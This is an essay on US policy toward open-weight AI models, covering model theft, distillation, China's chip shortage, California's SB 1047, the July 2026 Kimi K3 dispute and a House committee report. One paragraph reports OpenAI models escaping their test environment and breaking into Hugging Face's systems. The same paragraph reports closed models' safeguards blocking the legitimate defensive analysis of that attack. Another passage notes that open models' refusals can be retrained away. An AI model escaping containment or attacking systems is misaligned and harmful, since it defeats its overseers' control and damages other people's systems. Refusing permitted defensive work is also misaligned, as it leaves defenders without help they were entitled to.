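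The most useful estimate comes secondhand from DeepSeek. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a report by The Information that the company's researchers in October put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about three to six months. They thought it could widen to nine months if the United States shut off distillation completely. On those figures, distillation keeps China three to six months closer to the best American models, which is a long time in this industry.

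That is a serious leak, but closed developers can act against it. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation far more aggressively since September, according to Parekh, and Chinese researchers say suspicious accounts now get weaker answers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over the answers people collect from it.

### What a copy needs to run

China needs chips to use a model, however it gets a copy. Distillation also requires China to train its own model, the stage that takes the most computing power. Having the weights lets it skip that stage. In Withers's view, publishing weights therefore gets around American limits on chip exports, because a Chinese lab can download a model it could not have trained. Stolen weights would also get around those limits.

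China is short of chips by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

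Running a stolen model takes much less computing power than training a new one. The 1.4-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 11 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which hold 128 gigabytes each. With 32 chips per copy, which leaves plenty of room for working memory, the roughly 105,000 such chips operating at Horinger could run about 3,300 copies at once. That would be ample for an intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software. It might not be enough to serve a large share of China's population, and it would not close the gap in training the next model.

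The chip shortage limits what China can do with any American model, but it may limit the use of a stolen one more than a published one. Chinese companies have relied heavily on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and Parekh says Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way. American rules that took effect in November require licenses for such arrangements in five countries. Where a Chinese company can still rent chips, it can run a published American model openly, but running a stolen one would mean putting the weights on a foreign company's computers, where they might be discovered.

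## Whether restrictions burden only American developers

The third step of the argument, that restrictions deny China nothing and burden only Americans, rests on the assumption that the labs' security will stay weak. Critics reply that if China can steal closed models, the United States should make them harder to steal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, made this argument in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He quotes Andreessen's lines about Swiss cheese and nightly downloads with evident approval, but concludes that the labs need better security.

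### Securing the labs

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights were not especially valuable to steal. He worried more about the algorithmic secrets behind its successors, which he thought could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He roughly estimated that American export controls on chips only tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. He believed a lab could keep such secrets because perhaps only dozens of its people need the details of any one breakthrough. He noted that trading firms keep their secrets, although one employee could give away a firm's edge in an hour's conversation.

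Aschenbrenner thinks labs could probably stop ordinary industrial espionage on their own. Stopping a full-scale effort by Chinese intelligence would "only be possible with government help", since the government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after a crash program by the company, China could probably still steal the weights of a far more advanced model if that were its first priority, and that cutting China's chances below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner thus comes close to recommending the government takeover that Andreessen had presented as absurd.

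Later proposals are milder. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, wants to give American labs the option of reaching RAND's top security level within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders. In November 2026 the chairs of two House committees recommended sharing more information about threats and strengthening defenses.

Better security would change the arithmetic of delay. In the earlier example, where theft took two months and catching up took eight, a 60% chance of theft gave an average delay of 4.4 months. If the labs cut that chance to 30%, the average delay would be

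0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 months.

A restriction on open weights would then deny China more than it would now. That doesn't mean the government should impose one, because it could instead help the closed labs protect their models while leaving other developers free to publish theirs.

Strict security would also slow research, according to *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments, see fewer results from other teams, and lose easy access to the newest models, which much safety research needs. Some of the hardware RAND recommends for its top security level did not exist at the time, and the author thought the labs were at least several years from even a minimal version of that level. The author still considers these burdens "a minimal price to pay" for a company building something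 so dangerous.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow American labs, but argues that America would do better to keep an edge that grows at 90% of full speed than to have China steal all of it. The comparison favors his position because it assumes that everything would leak at once without the extra security. A lab slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress every year, so security is worthwhile only if it preserves at least that much of the lead.

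Such protection may also fail. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought its level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, a lab could spend heavily and still lose its models to China, though it would keep them from weaker thieves. Few companies could afford this level of security. A rule requiring it might leave the best models with a handful of firms, and in July 2026 a16z signed an open letter warning that a few closed models would become "single points of failure".

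### The security clause in California's bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in February 2024, would have made part of this remedy compulsory. In its later form it covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorized access, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, such as a state hacking service, that breaks into an organization and stays there. Developers would also have had to report any theft of weights within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

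On 2 August 2024, five months after Andreessen's post, his firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. The letter (a16z, 2024) lists "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" among obligations that are "expensive and burdensome to comply with", especially for startups. The quotation stops just before the bill explains the protections' purpose. Ramaswamy never mentions the theft of models, but he does warn that the bill itself could expose secrets, since a competitor or "bad actor" might use a public records request to read a developer's safety reports. The bill's later text exempts those reports from such requests.

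A person can consistently think that the labs are badly guarded and that SB 1047 was a bad law. The letter raises many other objections, including vagueness, criminal penalties for false certifications, and conflict with the US Constitution. Changes to the bill weakened some of these objections. The later text limits the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls, and a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer only if the computing costs it more than $10 million.

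The security clause also posed a real problem for open models. It required developers to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" as well as theft, and no developer can control what others do to a model they have downloaded. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make this point in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, but they describe the clause as covering misuse and modification and leave out unauthorized access.

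*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, by another critic, called the duty to withstand sophisticated attackers the bill's "single biggest flaw". It quoted a version without the word "reasonable". That version would have been harsh if no company can stop a leading state. But a16z neither argued that the task was impossible nor proposed limiting the clause to closed models. If the firm had thought Chinese theft was urgent, it should have tried to save this part of the bill. The governor vetoed the whole bill.

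### Keeping models from people other than China

The theft argument does not cover criminals and terrorists, who have less chance than China of stealing a closed model. If a model's weights are open, they can also get around its safeguards by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The two House chairs' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), puts the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars of computing.

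The report gives two recent examples. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Within weeks, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

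Both examples involve Chinese models, so a limit on American ones would have prevented neither. They suggest a different argument against restrictions, that China will publish it anyway, which has better evidence than the claim that China will steal it. But this argument applies only to American models that are no better than those Chinese companies have already published. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Keeping an American frontier model closed could therefore still keep its capabilities from criminals for some months.

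Defenders also lose out during those months. That same July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

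The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights for President Biden, had much less evidence when it weighed such benefits and dangers in 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It counted only marginal risk, the danger that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. It weighed this risk against the benefits of letting more people do research, spreading control of the market, and allowing users to keep their data private.

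Andreessen's claim fits this test. If China already has the closed models, publishing similar ones adds little risk from China. But the NTIA does not use that reasoning in its executive summary, and its conclusion was provisional. It told the government to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, to set thresholds, and to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. Ramaswamy and Perault report only that it advised monitoring and no restrictions. The NTIA also admitted that if the government waits for evidence, proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after someone has released it.

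### Whether rules held American open models back

By 2026 a16z had stopped warning that regulation might make America lose its lead in open models, because America had already lost it. Ramaswamy and Perault write that "China is currently leading in open source AI development". They report that Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, had passed 700 million downloads, and that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study that a16z conducted with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so it is probably weak evidence about people who use ChatGPT directly.

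Their most striking number is that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It appears to come from Martin Casado, the a16z partner who wrote to the Senate in 2023. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) reports his remark in *The Economist* as meaning that up to 80% of the AI startups pitching to a16z use Chinese open models. That would be a share of all the startups pitching, not just those that use open-source tools. If a quarter of startups built on open models and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, only 20% of all startups would be using Chinese models. In either version, the figure seems to describe companies that sought funding from a single investor.

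China's lead is much smaller on a broader measure. According to the same post, a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models had 17% of downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones, which put China ahead for the first time.

Ramaswamy and Perault's history of the period mentions no American rule that could have caused this, and the White House's latest framework doesn't restrict open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

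| Date | Measure | What it did to American open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Senate proposal to license advanced models | Nothing, since it failed |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Started a study |
| July 2024 | NTIA report | Advised monitoring |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Nothing, since the governor vetoed it |
| January 2025 | Export rule on "AI diffusion" | Left open weights out |
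| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | Encouraged them |
| August 2026 | White House AI framework | Left open models out |

American companies that kept their best models closed in these years did so by choice. Since 2020, well before Biden's order, OpenAI had sold access to its leading models without publishing them.

The firm answers that the threat of rules was enough. Ramaswamy and Perault think early hostility "likely cast a shadow over open source development" and helped China take the lead. The description of a16z's podcast episode *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) goes further, saying that regulatory fear "killed American open-source development". Fear can change a company's plans. The 2024 letter points out that Apple and Meta had just held AI products back from the European Union because of its regulations.

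But those were regulations in another jurisdiction, and Ramaswamy and Perault don't name any American company that kept a model closed because it feared an American rule. The letter's footnotes list Llama 3.1-405B among the largest models then in existence. Meta had published its weights in July 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. The firm says the political tide turned in 2024 and 2025, yet China's position kept improving afterwards.

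Another explanation is price competition from China. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidized computing, and charge prices that American developers struggle to match. Such competition would hurt American open models even if nobody in Washington had proposed a restriction.

The burden would still be real. If the government forbade American companies to publish strong models, developers who wanted open weights could turn to Chinese ones. a16z's newer case is mainly about the danger of depending on those models. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that whoever supplies the models others build on will influence the norms built into them. Andreessen had imagined American research flowing to China every night, but his firm now worries about Chinese models coming to America. That concern would apply even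 if every American lab were perfectly secure.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

The newer case was soon tested when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Uren notes that different independent rankings put it first, second and third in the world, though Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. It was also far cheaper than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

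Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Parts of the government had wanted something similar for a year. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the options included sanctions on Chinese labs and legal liability for American companies that host their models. Kratsios, the White House science director, then accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company with good reason to complain about distillation, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

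On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including a16z, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models. The signers ask Washington to pay for shared computing and training data, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal measures. They treat distillation in general as legitimate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the best-known company that had not. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

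Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He said the ban would not stop criminals either, because they are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

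He asked the United States for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two assume that American policy can still slow China down, which contradicts the third step of the theft argument. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access to models helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense could take years.

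His third request, mandatory testing, is the one most likely to divide him from a16z. If a test can stop a release, requiring it restricts open weights in some cases. Passing would also be harder for an open model, because the tester has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. Ramaswamy and Perault had warned in April against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that open developers cannot realistically obey. Amodei answers that testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. Anthropic sells closed models, so such a rule would probably burden it less than it would burden Meta.

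After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Diplomacy may have mattered as much as the letter. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing.

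### What the House chairs want

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor why those companies used Chinese models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it worked and cost little. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace Huawei's and similar equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than hardware, since anyone can rename a model and build it into another product.

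Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would have companies keep a list of the AI components in their products. They also call for an American open-weight initiative, because the United States has no open model that can compete on price and performance. They accuse Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with American AI, yet Chinese companies could presumably download whatever that initiative publishes.
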